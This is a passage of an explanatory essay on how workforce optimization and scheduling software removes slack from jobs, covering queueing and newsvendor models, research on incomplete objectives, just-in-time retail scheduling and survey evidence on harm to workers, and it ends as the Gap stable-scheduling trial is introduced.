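# How optimization systems remove slack from work, and the harms that follow

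## What slack does, and why efficiency objectives remove it

Many employers use software to decide how many people work, when they work and how fast. Shops and restaurants match shifts to predicted sales, warehouse operators set hourly item targets, delivery companies plan routes to the minute, and airlines roster crews with as few idle hours as the rules allow. These programs are optimization systems, which search many possible plans for the one that scores best on some measure, usually cost or output. They often save money, and much of the saving comes from removing slack.

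Slack is capacity beyond what the expected workload needs. It keeps the work going when two people call in sick or twice the usual number of customers come in, but on an ordinary day it looks like waste because nobody uses it. Arguments about workplace optimization are largely about how much slack an employer can remove, and who bears the consequences when there isn't enough.

### The forms of slack

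A café that expects enough work for three people and schedules four has slack in staff. A plumber who leaves half an hour free between appointments has slack in time, and a household with an unopened carton of milk behind the one in use has slack in stock. Slack can also be latitude, a worker's or manager's freedom to change the pace, order or method of the work. A hotel cleaner who can choose which room to do next can leave the worst one until a colleague is free to help. Slack placed at a particular point to absorb variation, such as an airline's reserve crew, is a buffer.

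One kind of buffer can replace another. In *To Pull or Not to Pull*, the industrial engineers Hopp and Spearman (2004) distinguish buffers of inventory, capacity and time, and argue that managers can choose the mix but cannot avoid buffers altogether: "If variability exists, it will be buffered somehow." A factory that cuts its inventory without adding another buffer will first deliver late, so its customers provide a time buffer by waiting. If they then cancel their orders, machines will stand idle, leaving the factory with an unwanted capacity buffer.

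Much the same happens when a restaurant stops scheduling a spare server. Demand on Friday nights varies as much as before, so either diners wait longer or the remaining servers absorb the variation by skipping breaks and walking faster. Hopp and Spearman do not list workers' effort as a buffer, but it can be the cheapest one for an employer to use because the accounts do not record it.

### Objective, choices and constraints

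An optimizer has three parts. The choices are the quantities the program may set, such as the number of people at work in each half hour. The objective is the quantity the program is designed to raise or lower. Employers' systems usually use an efficiency objective, such as labor cost per sale or items handled per hour. The constraints are limits that every plan must meet, even if meeting them worsens the result on the objective.

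A protection for workers is much stronger as a constraint in the scheduling program than as a term in its objective. If eleven hours of rest between shifts is a constraint, the program can't schedule less, however much money that would save. If short rest only adds a ten-dollar penalty to the score, the program will shorten someone's rest whenever that saves more than ten dollars.

A cost that appears in neither place has no influence on the plan. It is an uncounted cost, which somebody bears but which does not enter the objective. The count can be narrow in published staffing models. *The Timing of Staffing Decisions in Hospital Operating Rooms* sets out a method for choosing nurse numbers when the day's workload is uncertain, and its variable costs are regular and overtime wages. The method therefore accounts for a nurse's tiredness in the eleventh hour only to the extent that the overtime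 premium happens to match it.

Whether a system keeps slack also depends on how it represents demand. If it plans for a single forecast, say enough demand at noon to occupy 20 workers, a 21st worker adds only cost, so the best plan never includes one. The calculation gives spare capacity a value only if it allows for the chance that the forecast is wrong, and that value depends on how much delays and shortages cost.

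### Why waits grow faster than utilization

A simple queue illustrates what spare capacity buys. Take a post office with one clerk. Utilization, written *u*, is the share of the clerk's working time that customers fill. The average time a customer spends in line is

average wait = service time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

At 80 percent utilization the wait is 4 service times, or 20 minutes if each customer needs five minutes at the counter. At 90 percent it is 9 service times (45 minutes), and at 95 percent it is 19 (95 minutes). Going from 80 to 90 percent lets the clerk serve one-eighth more customers but more than doubles the wait. Going from 90 to 95 percent more than doubles the wait again, while adding only one-eighteenth more customers.

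The reason is that a clerk who is idle at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the crowd that arrives at eleven. Once a line has formed, the clerk can shorten it only with spare capacity, which at 95 percent utilization is a twentieth of the day.

The formula assumes a single server, customers who arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and service times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most visits are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that no one leaves before being served, and its results are averages over a long run. Real workplaces depart from all of these conditions. For example, a call center with two hundred agents can run at a much higher utilization than a lone clerk for the same wait, because a long call ties up only one agent.

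Kingman's formula, which dates from 1961, relaxes the assumption about the pattern of arrivals and service. For a single server it gives, approximately,

average wait ≈ service time × *u* / (1 − *u*) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2

Here *c*ₐ is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for service times. The approximation is most accurate when the server is nearly always busy. In the post office both coefficients equal 1, so the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If both fall to 0.5, the factor falls to a quarter, and the wait at 90 percent utilization drops from 9 service times to 2.25. The clerk could then work at 94 percent utilization with the same wait that customers previously had at 80 percent. If both coefficients rise to 1.5, the wait at 90 percent is about 20 service times.

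A manager who wants short waits can either keep spare capacity or make the work steadier. Removing the spare capacity without making the work steadier makes people wait longer. When the work cannot wait, because a patient needs turning or a truck leaves at six, workers have to do each task faster instead.

### A staffing example

Suppose an employer must decide how many workers to schedule for a shift before knowing how busy it will be. The number of workers needed is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Each surplus worker costs $20, and each missing worker costs $80 in lost business and strain on the people working.

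Adding one more worker is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing that person, times 80, exceeds the chance of not needing them, times 20. The two sides balance when the probability that demand stays within the plan is 80 / (80 + 20), or 0.8. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor model, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, give the general rule:

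*F*(*Q*\*) = *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ)

*Q*\* is the best plan, *F* is the probability that demand is no higher than the plan, *C*ᵤ is the cost of each unit short, and *C*ₒ is the cost of each unit too many. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best plan is about 23.4 workers. In practice that means 23 or 24, a buffer of three or four people over the average need.

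Now suppose that only 20 of the 80 dollars is lost business. The other 60 is strain on the staff, who skip breaks, get sore backs and are too tired to do anything in the evening. The software's objective leaves this strain out. The ratio becomes 20 / (20 + 20), or one half, so the software's best plan is the 50 percent point of the distribution, which is exactly 20 workers, with no buffer.

The average results per shift, with the full cost of strain put back in for comparison, are as follows.

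| | Plan for 23.4 workers | Plan for 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with too few staff | 20% | 50% |
| Cost that the employer counts | $85 | $64 |
| Strain on staff, uncounted | $27 | $96 |
| Total | $112 | $160 |

The employer saves 21 dollars a shift, and the staff bear another 69 dollars' worth of strain. The program made no error, since 20 workers is the correct solution to the problem someone gave it. The best plan doesn't always match the average need. If the program counted the cost of a missing worker as 10 dollars, the best plan would be about 18.3 workers, fewer than an average shift needs.

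The example makes two important simplifications. It assumes that a fifth missing worker strains the others no more than the first, though each absence probably adds more strain than the last. It also gives strain a dollar value, which is the hard part in practice and one reason the figure is usually left out. If someone entered the 60 dollars, the same program would restore the buffer with no other change.

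Olivares and colleagues used data from 258 heart operations at one hospital to infer how it weighed idle operating rooms against overruns. They compared the room time the hospital had reserved with the time each operation took, then worked out which weights would make those reservations optimal. The hospital had reserved 338 minutes on average, and the operations had taken 367. By this estimate, it gave idle room time about 60 percent more weight than overruns and the long hours they cause for staff.

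A planner who reserves too little time may care little about overruns, or may honestly expect the surgery to go faster than it does, and the pattern of overruns alone cannot show which. Surgeons also have a motive to give low estimates, because a short case is easier to fit into the schedule. When Olivares and colleagues assumed that forecasts were 20 percent below the true durations, a figure they took from earlier studies, the result reversed, and overruns weighed about twice as much as idle time. The data come from a single hospital with an unusual arrangement of one heart operating room a day, so neither result should be generalized far. Under either explanation, around six in ten operations ran over the reserved time.

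Some of the harms that an efficiency objective leaves out also affect the employer. *Nursevendor Problem*, which uses data from the emergency department of a large urban hospital, reports absence rates consistent with nurses avoiding shifts on which they expect a heavy workload. A planner who treats absence as a fixed percentage will therefore schedule too few nurses, because some stay home when they expect a shift to be understaffed. *Nurse Staffing Under Absenteeism* (Ryu and Jiang, 2025) builds the same dependence into a planning method. The hospitals it considers respond to shortages with float pools, whose nurses go wherever a unit is short, and with training that lets a nurse work in several units. Both are forms of slack, though sharing it among units makes it cheaper to keep. In cases like these, a better model of the employer's own interest would restore part of the buffer, but it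 would still leave out strain that doesn't lead to absence, resignation or mistakes.

### Paying for the part of the job that someone can measure

Economists had earlier met the same problem in designing pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer who cannot observe effort directly and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The wage is a fixed sum plus a commission on whatever the employer can measure. Most earlier models had a single task, where a commission only makes people work harder. With several tasks, it also shifts their attention from one to another.

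One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. In the example, the job is worth nothing to the owner without some attention to detail, and the contractor minds an hour of work equally whether it goes into speed or detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still does a certain amount of work and, having no reason to favor speed or detail, is willing to divide it as the owner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

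Much depends on the conditions. The result needs effort that moves freely between tasks, an unmeasured task that the job cannot do without, and people who will do some work with no bonus at all. Change the first of these and the conclusion can reverse. In the more general version with two tasks, the numerator of the formula for the best commission is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same energy, *C*₁₂ is positive and the commission should be lower. If doing one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a reward for the measured task helps the unmeasured one as well.

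How much damage an efficiency objective does at work depends partly on whether speed and care compete. A worker with a fixed number of seconds per item probably has to lift less carefully to lift faster. But a tidy stockroom may make people both faster and safer, so a speed target does less damage there.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest alternatives to weaker bonuses. An employer can measure the neglected task, and they note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. The employer can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another, or restrict what people may do. "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," they write, and employers use them widely where performance is hard to assess. They have in mind rules against personal business on company time. A cap on the pace of work would also be a constraint, but it would benefit the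 worker.

### What happens to attributes left out of an objective

A contractor on a fixed wage still gives some attention to detail out of habit or pride, but a program has no equivalent motive. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an optimizer pursues an objective that covers only part of what its user values.

In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and the user would like more of each. The objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute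 in the objective. This would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

Suppose workers spend a shift of 480 paid minutes either handling items or resting, and the objective counts items handled. An optimizer that treats people as tireless will turn every minute of rest above the minimum into handling time, leaving only the rest required by law, the contract or the human body.

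That alone does not prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and some of the rest might have been worth less than the goods. Their second theorem gives the exact conditions under which loss is certain and unlimited. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. This is typically due to diminishing returns, where each further gain in a mentioned attribute is worth less compared with the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far before it reaches its minimum. When both conditions hold, continued optimization leaves the user worse off than at the start, and eventually worse off than any given level. Choosing different *J* attributes or a different algorithm does not prevent this.

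The loss may come late. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends online content value four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The objective includes only the first two. As the system optimizes, total value rises, levels off and then falls. If a staffing or routing system followed the same course, a successful pilot would be weak evidence of how it would perform after managers had tuned it for several years.

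The model does not fit a workplace exactly. In the staffing example, the plan stopped at 20 workers rather than falling to zero because a missing worker still cost the employer 20 dollars. Below that point, further cuts would have raised the strain without improving the score, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. Employers' and workers' interests overlap in many such places, and workers can quit. A more fundamental difference is that the model has only one user, who is harmed by the incomplete objective and wants to fix it. When the objective leaves out someone else's rest, the user may be quite satisfied with the result.

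Writing a complete objective, the obvious solution, is routinely impossible, according to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares objectives with contracts. People who draft contracts leave some things out by mistake and others on purpose, because a court could not enforce the clause or because a judge will later know more than they do now. Designers of AI systems have similar reasons for leaving things out, including engineering limits on which rewards they can use.

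Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider two ways to work with an objective that stays incomplete. If the optimizer must hold every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain in the score is a real gain, but the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The user can instead revise the objective regularly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This produces steady improvement if the optimizer does not destroy resources needlessly or change the world faster than the user can react. In a workplace, the nearest equivalents would be a fixed limit on pace or hours and a regular renegotiation of targets. Another possible protection against badly specified objectives is to limit the optimizer's power, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss this. For an employer, that might mean stopping at 85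 percent utilization when the software could reach 95.

### The case against slack

Slack costs money, and much of it is waste. In the staffing example, planning for 28 workers costs a total of 163 dollars a shift, including the full cost of strain, which is slightly more than planning with no buffer. An employer who has never calculated these costs could easily schedule too many workers.

Manufacturers also argue that slack hides problems. The Toyota Production System, which its followers later renamed lean production, treats large stocks of half-finished parts as a cover for unreliable machines and poor workmanship. When the pile between two workstations is small, the next worker finds a faulty part within minutes, while the cause is still easy to trace. A run of bad parts also soon stops the line, so managers have to deal with it. Hopp and Spearman list better quality among the widely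 cited benefits of such systems. The argument is based on how the line works, not on a trial. Simulation studies they review, from 1983 and 1987, attributed most of the gain to accompanying improvements in the factory and little to the low stock itself. Cutting stock exposes faults, but someone still needs time to repair them.

According to Hopp and Spearman, Toyota made that time by running two ten-hour shifts a day with two-hour gaps between them, when car plants generally ran three shifts. Crews used the gaps for maintenance, and a shift that had fallen behind could use them to catch up. The company also kept extra staff on the line to help operators who had problems. It had replaced a buffer of stock with a buffer of capacity, which it reduced once the work had become steadier. Kingman's formula supports reducing variability before reducing spare capacity. Hopp and Spearman therefore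 define lean production as production with the lowest cost of buffering, and they object to popular accounts that describe it only as the reduction of waste.

They also describe Moog, a maker of precision valves that one of them advised. Moog first cleared away the obvious waste. It then added stock between its fabrication and assembly departments, which cut the customer's wait from 16–20 weeks to under 4. Next it steadied the flow through assembly, where lead time fell from 23 days to 6 and service rose from below 50 percent to above 95 percent. It reduced the stock only after that. Productivity rose by more than 5 percent. This is an adviser's account of a client, with no comparison factory, but it at least shows that adding slack can be a step toward efficiency.

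Outside the factory, the argument about slack has mostly concerned innovation. Since 1948 the manufacturer 3M has let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects, and it credits the policy with the Post-it Note. Google credits a similar 20 percent rule with Gmail. MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* adds that few companies, if any, have kept such programs going as long as 3M has. Both success stories come from the companies themselves, and nobody publishes a list of the side projects that failed.

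Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, found that across 264 departments of two multinational corporations, innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell. Their explanation is that spare resources let people try things that might fail, but also loosen discipline, so that weak projects survive. In a later article on the same departments, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) concluded that managers should look for an intermediate amount of slack instead of asking whether it is good or bad. The evidence is a survey, so it cannot establish that changing slack would change innovation, and two companies are a narrow base for generalizing.

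*Organizational slack*, an analysis of 529 Taiwanese high-technology companies between 1997 and 2005, reports a different curve, a U shape in which companies with little slack and companies with a lot both did better than those in the middle. It measured company performance rather than innovation, and the relationship varied with strategy and the kind of slack, so its results do not flatly contradict the innovation findings. Together, though, the results make it hard to name a single right amount of slack. Innovation and performance are also both returns to the company, so an employer could do as well as possible on either and still have a schedule that leaves its staff to absorb the extra work on every busy night.

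## Software that fits shifts to forecast demand

Customers arrive in peaks, so a shop needs more workers at some hours than at others. Many employers use just-in-time scheduling, setting shifts a few days ahead and changing them at short notice to follow forecast or actual demand. This lets them cut spare staff without leaving customers in line, because the slack moves from paid shifts to workers' unpaid time, such as an evening that a cashier keeps free in case the store calls.

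### From a sales forecast to a shift

The software predicts sales, transactions or visitors for each day, then for every 15 or 30 minutes. The journalist Brigid Schulte writes in Washington Monthly that these predictions use data such as past sales, weather patterns and consumer preferences. At a juice chain, a hot day means extra staff for the lunchtime rush, according to The Nation's *Just Hours*.

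The software then converts the forecast into hours of work using a labor standard, which is the time an employer allows for one unit of a task, such as five minutes per sale or two minutes per carton in a delivery. Employers can set the standard by timing people at the task or by dividing past working hours by past sales. The second method can carry past staff shortages forward. If staff got through last December by skipping breaks, using that month's average builds the same pace into future schedules.

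The software divides the minutes of work in each interval by the length of the interval to get the number of people the store needs. It then chooses shifts that cover those numbers and assigns each shift to a worker. A manager checks the schedule and publishes it, perhaps a week ahead. The manager later changes it by calling someone in, asking a worker to stay on or sending people home.

### The assignment problem

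The mathematician George Dantzig gave the choice of shifts its standard form in 1954, in a note on staffing toll booths. In the simplest version, the program finds the numbers *x*ⱼ that

minimize Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *a*ₜⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ *r*ₜ for every interval *t*

Each *j* is a permitted shift, such as noon to seven, and *x*ⱼ is the number of people who work it, which must be a whole number. The wage cost of the shift is *c*ⱼ. The coefficient *a*ₜⱼ is 1 if the shift covers interval *t* and 0 otherwise, and *r*ₜ is the number of people the store needs in that interval. Practical systems also assign specific people to shifts.

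Some of workers' interests usually enter the program as constraints. It must not schedule people when they have said they cannot work, give a minor an illegally late shift, or leave out a required meal break. Overtime enters the objective as a higher wage. The program normally leaves out other interests, such as steady hours from week to week, enough hours to pay the rent, and shifts long enough to justify the bus ride. Advance notice is harder to include because it depends on when the manager publishes the schedule and how often it changes afterward. To protect it, the program would need a penalty for every change to the posted schedule. An agreement can turn some of these interests into constraints. The Nation reports that a union contract at Bloomingdale's flagship store in New York guaranteed part-timers 20 hours a week and 21 days' notice.

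The availability constraint is also weaker than it looks, because workers may lose hours by using it. Schulte describes Sam Hughes, who took a job at a supermarket deli in Oregon and asked for 30 predictable hours a week, with four hours free for medical appointments. Hughes got 20 erratic hours, then 14 after asking for two more hours off one week. Hours can fall even when no one means to punish the worker, because a program has fewer shifts to assign to someone who is available less often.

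### A store day

Take a small store that opens from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. and allows five minutes of work per sale.

| Hours | Forecast sales per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m.–noon | 24 | 120 | 2 |
| Noon–2 p.m. | 48 | 240 | 4 |
| 2–5 p.m. | 24 | 120 | 2 |
| 5–7 p.m. | 60 | 300 | 5 |
| 7–8 p.m. | 24 | 120 | 2 |

The day needs at least 30 hours of labor, which cost $450 at $15 an hour. One schedule that meets this minimum has two people working from 10 to 2, two from noon to 7, two from 5 to 8, and one from 5 to 7. The person working from 5 to 7 earns $30 before tax. Every 30-hour schedule includes such short stretches, because the number of staff rises from two to five at 5 p.m. and the store closes at 8, so at least three people must start at 5 and work three hours or less.

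The manager could instead ask the two people who opened the store to come back from 5 to 8. They would work split shifts, with seven paid hours spread over a ten-hour day and an unpaid gap in the middle. The wage bill is the same, but the store needs five people that day instead of seven. If the employer has trouble finding staff, or if each extra person adds a fixed cost, the split shifts score better on the program's objective.

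If everyone must work a single unbroken shift of at least four hours, the best schedule has the three evening workers start at 4 and stay until 8. It uses 34 hours and costs $510, 13 percent more than without the rule. The extra $60 pays for four hours of spare staff, mostly between 4 and 5 p.m.

Stores use on-call shifts because demand forecasts are uncertain. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a store will need a sixth person from 5 to 8 in the evening. Scheduling that person costs $45, while keeping them on call and paying them only if they are needed costs $13.50 on average. Over ten such evenings, the worker has to keep all ten free, arrange childcare and turn down other work, but is paid for an average of three.

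The labor standard matters as much as the optimizer. The schedule in the table fills every minute, so the store has slack only if the five minutes allowed per customer include some. If head office cuts the standard to four minutes, the evening requirement falls from five people to four and the day's minimum from 30 hours to 28. With the same number of customers, each remaining worker has to serve 15 an hour on a busy evening instead of 12.

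### How swings in sales reach the paycheck

An employer that guarantees hours to some workers concentrates the variation on the others. Suppose a larger store needs 400 hours of work in an average week. Six full-timers have a guaranteed 40 hours each, and eight part-timers share the other 160, or 20 hours each. In a slow week the store needs 360 hours, 10 percent fewer. The full-timers still work 240, which leaves 120 for the part-timers. Each of them gets 15 hours, and at $15 an hour their pay falls from $300 to $225. In general,

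percentage change in part-timers' hours = percentage change in total hours × total hours / part-timers' hours

so a 10 percent change in the store's needs becomes a 25 percent change in a part-timer's pay. If the manager protects a few favored part-timers, the rest lose more. Adrian Ugalde, a former Target employee whom Schulte interviewed, worked 20 hours one week and 12 the next, and regularly asked coworkers to give up shifts so that he could keep his health insurance.

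Payroll records confirm that pay varies mostly because of changes in hours rather than wage rates. In *Earnings Instability*, Ganong, Noel and colleagues (2024) found that monthly changes in earnings had a standard deviation of 28 percent, compared with 2 percent for changes in base wages. Hourly workers had much less stable pay than salaried ones. According to Chicago Booth, the data run from 2010 to 2023 and cover two to four million workers at any given time. JPMorganChase, which supplied the data, attributes most of the instability to employers' changes in hours rather than to seasons or unpaid leave. The study covers the economy broadly, so it measures how much changes in hours affect pay across all scheduling methods.

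### Starbucks in 2014

The practice became widely known through Jodi Kantor's New York Times article *Working Anything but 9 to 5*, published in August 2014. Kantor followed Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista in San Diego with a four-year-old son. Navarro earned $9 an hour, took home $400 to $500 every two weeks, and rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the week began. She could not commit to the last few classes of her degree. Arguments over her erratic hours contributed to her having to leave the home of an aunt who looked after her son. She feared that if she asked for steadier hours, she would be given fewer.

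Starbucks responded within a day or so by promising to post hours a week ahead and make its scheduling software more flexible, as Hill reported in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014). A year later, *The Grind* (2015), a survey by the campaign group Center for Popular Democracy, concluded that Starbucks was not keeping its commitments and that the drive to minimize stores' labor costs took precedence. The group was campaigning for scheduling laws, so its survey is weaker evidence than an independent one would be. Kantor's article describes one worker, so it cannot show how common her situation was.

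### What the Shift Project surveys found

The fullest evidence on that question comes from the Shift Project, led by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. In *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (2018), they analyzed answers from 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large retail and food companies, whom they recruited with Facebook advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Sixteen percent had less than three days' notice of their schedules, and 63 percent had less than two weeks. In the previous month, 13 percent had lost a shift with less than a day's warning and 26 percent had worked on call. Half had worked a "clopening", which means closing the store and opening it again less than 11 hours later. Forty percent said their household income varied from week to week.

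Workers with less stable schedules were worse off, even after adjusting for wages, usual hours, time in the job and family circumstances. Of those who had lost a shift at short notice, 65 percent reported more than a little psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. About 35 percent of workers with few unstable scheduling conditions slept well, compared with 15 percent of those with five or more. The links with pay were smaller. In the statistical model, a raise of $4 an hour was associated with distress 2 percentage points lower, while not having to work on call was associated with distress 15 points lower.

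Schneider and Harknett attribute 76 percent of the link with distress to conflict between work and private life, and 42 percent to economic insecurity. The figures add up to more than 100 because the two overlap. But three of the four questions about conflict mention the work schedule directly, so part of that strong connection comes from the wording.

The newest results are consistent with the earlier ones. In *The Double Bind of Precarious Work*, Woods, Harknett and Schneider (2026) used data from 37,615 workers, nearly all surveyed between 2021 and 2024. They counted how many of five conditions each worker faced: a canceled shift, a changed shift, on-call work, a clopening, and less than two weeks' notice. With each additional condition, the share of workers who were highly distressed was 5 percentage points higher, and the share who slept well was 3 points lower. Thirty percent of workers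 with all five conditions felt well supported by coworkers, compared with 57 percent of workers with none.

Several of the group's studies report effects on families. *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (Harknett and Schneider, 2020) links parents' unstable schedules to more complicated and informal childcare and to behavior problems in young children. The Shift Project's latest summary of results (2026) reports that these parents' children had more wheezing episodes and more emergency visits for asthma, and that the effects on parents' stress and time with their children vary by scheduling practice. In *Predictably Unstable*, Harknett, Bruey and Kuhlman (2026) followed 6,918 workers between 2019 and 2024 and found that couples were more likely to separate when one partner had an unstable schedule, especially if that partner was a man.

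Surveys like these are good at measuring how common a practice is and which groups report worse health. The main doubt is whether the schedules cause the poor health. Managers may give the worst shifts to people who are already struggling, or people in difficulty may have to accept jobs that others refuse. Schneider and Harknett found that the results held when they compared workers at the same employer, so they do not arise simply because companies with bad schedules attract unhealthier staff. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot exclude favoritism within a store. The schedule and the distress are also both reported by the same person at the same time, and an exhausted worker may remember more canceled shifts.

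Woods and colleagues followed 1,861 workers over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them. When a worker's schedule became less stable, support from friends and coworkers declined, though by somewhat less than the comparison between workers suggested. The link between unstable schedules and practical help, such as a loan of $200 or a place to stay, largely disappeared. This test didn't cover sleep or distress, but it is a reason to treat the larger gaps between workers as upper estimates of the effect of a better schedule.

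The sample is also limited, because only 1.2 percent of the times an advertisement appeared in 2016 and 2017 led to any survey data. Schneider and Harknett weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, sex and other traits, and found no sign that people with particular grievances had distorted the results. They also compared their figures with a conventional national survey of people in their thirties. In that survey, 57 percent of retail workers had more than a week's notice, compared with 64 percent in their own, which suggests that their sample does not greatly exaggerate short notice. The answers don't show whether software produced the schedules, because the questions were about what happened to workers' shifts and not how employers set them.

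### Late changes in a restaurant chain

Some late changes also reduce the employer's sales. Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Call to Duty*, analyzed 1,444,044 transactions at 25 restaurants of an American chain. The restaurants posted schedules a week ahead, but managers made late changes by giving servers extra shifts, mostly with two days' notice, or by asking them during a shift to stay longer.

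Yu explains the method in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*. The researchers compared the size of checks under each kind of schedule, adjusting for the server, the party size, the hour and the number of customers the server had already handled that day. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so servers kept late did not get customers who spent less. But managers keep people late when business is unexpectedly good, which would make late hours look more profitable than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates variation in schedules unrelated to such hidden factors.

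Checks were 4.4 percent smaller when the server was working extra hours with no notice. Meals took as long as before, but servers suggested extra or more expensive dishes less often. Extra shifts with two days' notice had no overall effect on checks, but raised them by 4.3 percent for the strongest sellers and lowered them by 1.9 percent for the weakest. Yu thinks the effects differed because shifts with notice lasted six hours on average, long enough to be worth rearranging a day for, while staying late added only two and a half hours of pay.

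A scheduling program that counts only wages will therefore use more last-minute extensions than is good even for the employer. When the researchers added the lost sales to a scheduling model, the best plan relied more on regular shifts and shifts with a little notice, and expected profit rose by up to 1 percent. This modest correction, like the hospital models that allow for nurses' absences, still leaves out burdens that fall only on the worker. So the finding that two days' notice did not hurt sales is weak support for Yu's suggestion that laws could require only a few days' notice.

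### Why employers want variable hours, and which workers do

Employers want flexible schedules because demand is uncertain, staff sometimes fail to turn up, and labor is a large share of costs in businesses with low profit margins. Yu puts the average net margin of restaurants at 3 to 5 percent. If a restaurant spends 30 percent of its sales on wages and keeps 4 percent as profit, cutting paid hours by a tenth without losing customers raises profit to 7 percent of sales. A manager who had to fix every shift two weeks ahead would have to either schedule more staff on ordinary days or accept longer waits on busy ones.

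Some workers also benefit from variation. In a survey of retail and food workers in Seattle that Yu cites, 33 percent wanted more hours, and picking up a shift that opens at short notice is often the only way to get them. Students and people with second jobs may value the freedom to change their hours from week to week. But a worker who loses a shift at noon has no such choice, and only 13 percent of the workers in Schneider and Harknett's first study had the main say over their own schedules.

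When asked, most workers say they prefer stability, though far from all do. A Shift Project (2022) brief on California found that 90 percent of fast food workers wanted more predictable schedules, compared with 63 percent of other service workers. Schneider and Harknett cite an experiment by the economists Mas and Pallais in which workers would give up 20 percent of their wages for a week's notice. They also cite a Federal Reserve survey in which half of workers would choose a stable job over a variable one that paid somewhat more, and 40 percent would do so even if the variable job paid a lot more. The others would take the higher pay or were undecided. An employer could offer variable shifts at a higher wage to those who want them, but it has no reason to pay more if its optimizer can assign those shifts to anyone at the ordinary wage.

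### Software, budgets and managers

Unstable work is much older than scheduling software. The Nation compares on-call retail workers with the longshoremen who gathered at the New York docks each morning a century ago to see whether a boss would pick them. Software made it easier to match staffing closely to demand. A manager with a spreadsheet can hardly recalculate the schedules of fifty people for every half hour of the week each time the forecast changes. A program can do it in minutes, so an employer can aim for a leaner schedule than anyone could have drawn up by hand.

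How lean a schedule gets depends on people's decisions. Matt Pillar, the editor of a retail technology magazine, argued after Kantor's article that Starbucks had mismanaged the controls in its Kronos software. Pillar (2015) had just visited several software vendors, who had an obvious interest in that view. But Bob Clements, the president of a consulting firm that advises employers on such systems, likewise told Schulte that predictable schedules are easy to achieve and that the retailer is responsible for the configuration. Schulte reports that companies in Australia and Europe use some of the same programs with different settings to comply with stricter labor laws.

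The labor budget, a ceiling on a store's hours or wages that head office often ties to sales, would put pressure on managers even if they wrote schedules on paper. If the store in the example has a budget of 28 hours for a day that needs 30, someone must decide which hours to leave understaffed. If sales then fall below the forecast, the manager can stay within budget only by sending people home. David Sciaudone, who managed a Sears automotive center in Connecticut, told Schulte that his supervisors threatened to fire him when he went over budget. Saravanan Kesavan, a business professor, says head offices apply this pressure partly because the cost of too few staff may be large but is hard to measure, while the cost of too many is smaller but highly visible.

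Forecasts also fail for reasons inside the company. Susan Lambert, who studies scheduling at the University of Chicago, attributes much of the instability to events the software does not account for, such as an unexpected shipment, a promotion headquarters announces at the last minute, or a visit from an executive. Better coordination within the company would prevent some of these changes without spare staff.

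No study described here measures how much of the instability comes from software and how much from budgets and managers. That would require comparing similar stores with the same budget, some with the software and some without it. The available evidence suggests that the software mostly carries out the employer's priorities, faster and in finer detail. Mud Bay, a pet supply chain with nearly 60 stores in Oregon and Washington, scheduled everyone by hand in Excel, asked staff for their preferences and published schedules three weeks ahead. When Schulte wrote about the company, it was introducing scheduling software to save managers' time and show workers where extra hours were available, not to cut labor.

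## Restoring stable hours: the Gap experiment and scheduling laws

If budgets and head-office decisions cause much of the instability in shop workers' hours, an employer should be able to reduce it even if customers stay just as unpredictable. The clothing retailer Gap tested this between November 2015 and August 2016 by trying steadier schedules in some of its stores and comparing those stores with others. The legal scholar Joan Williams led the trial with Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018), by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, reported the first results.

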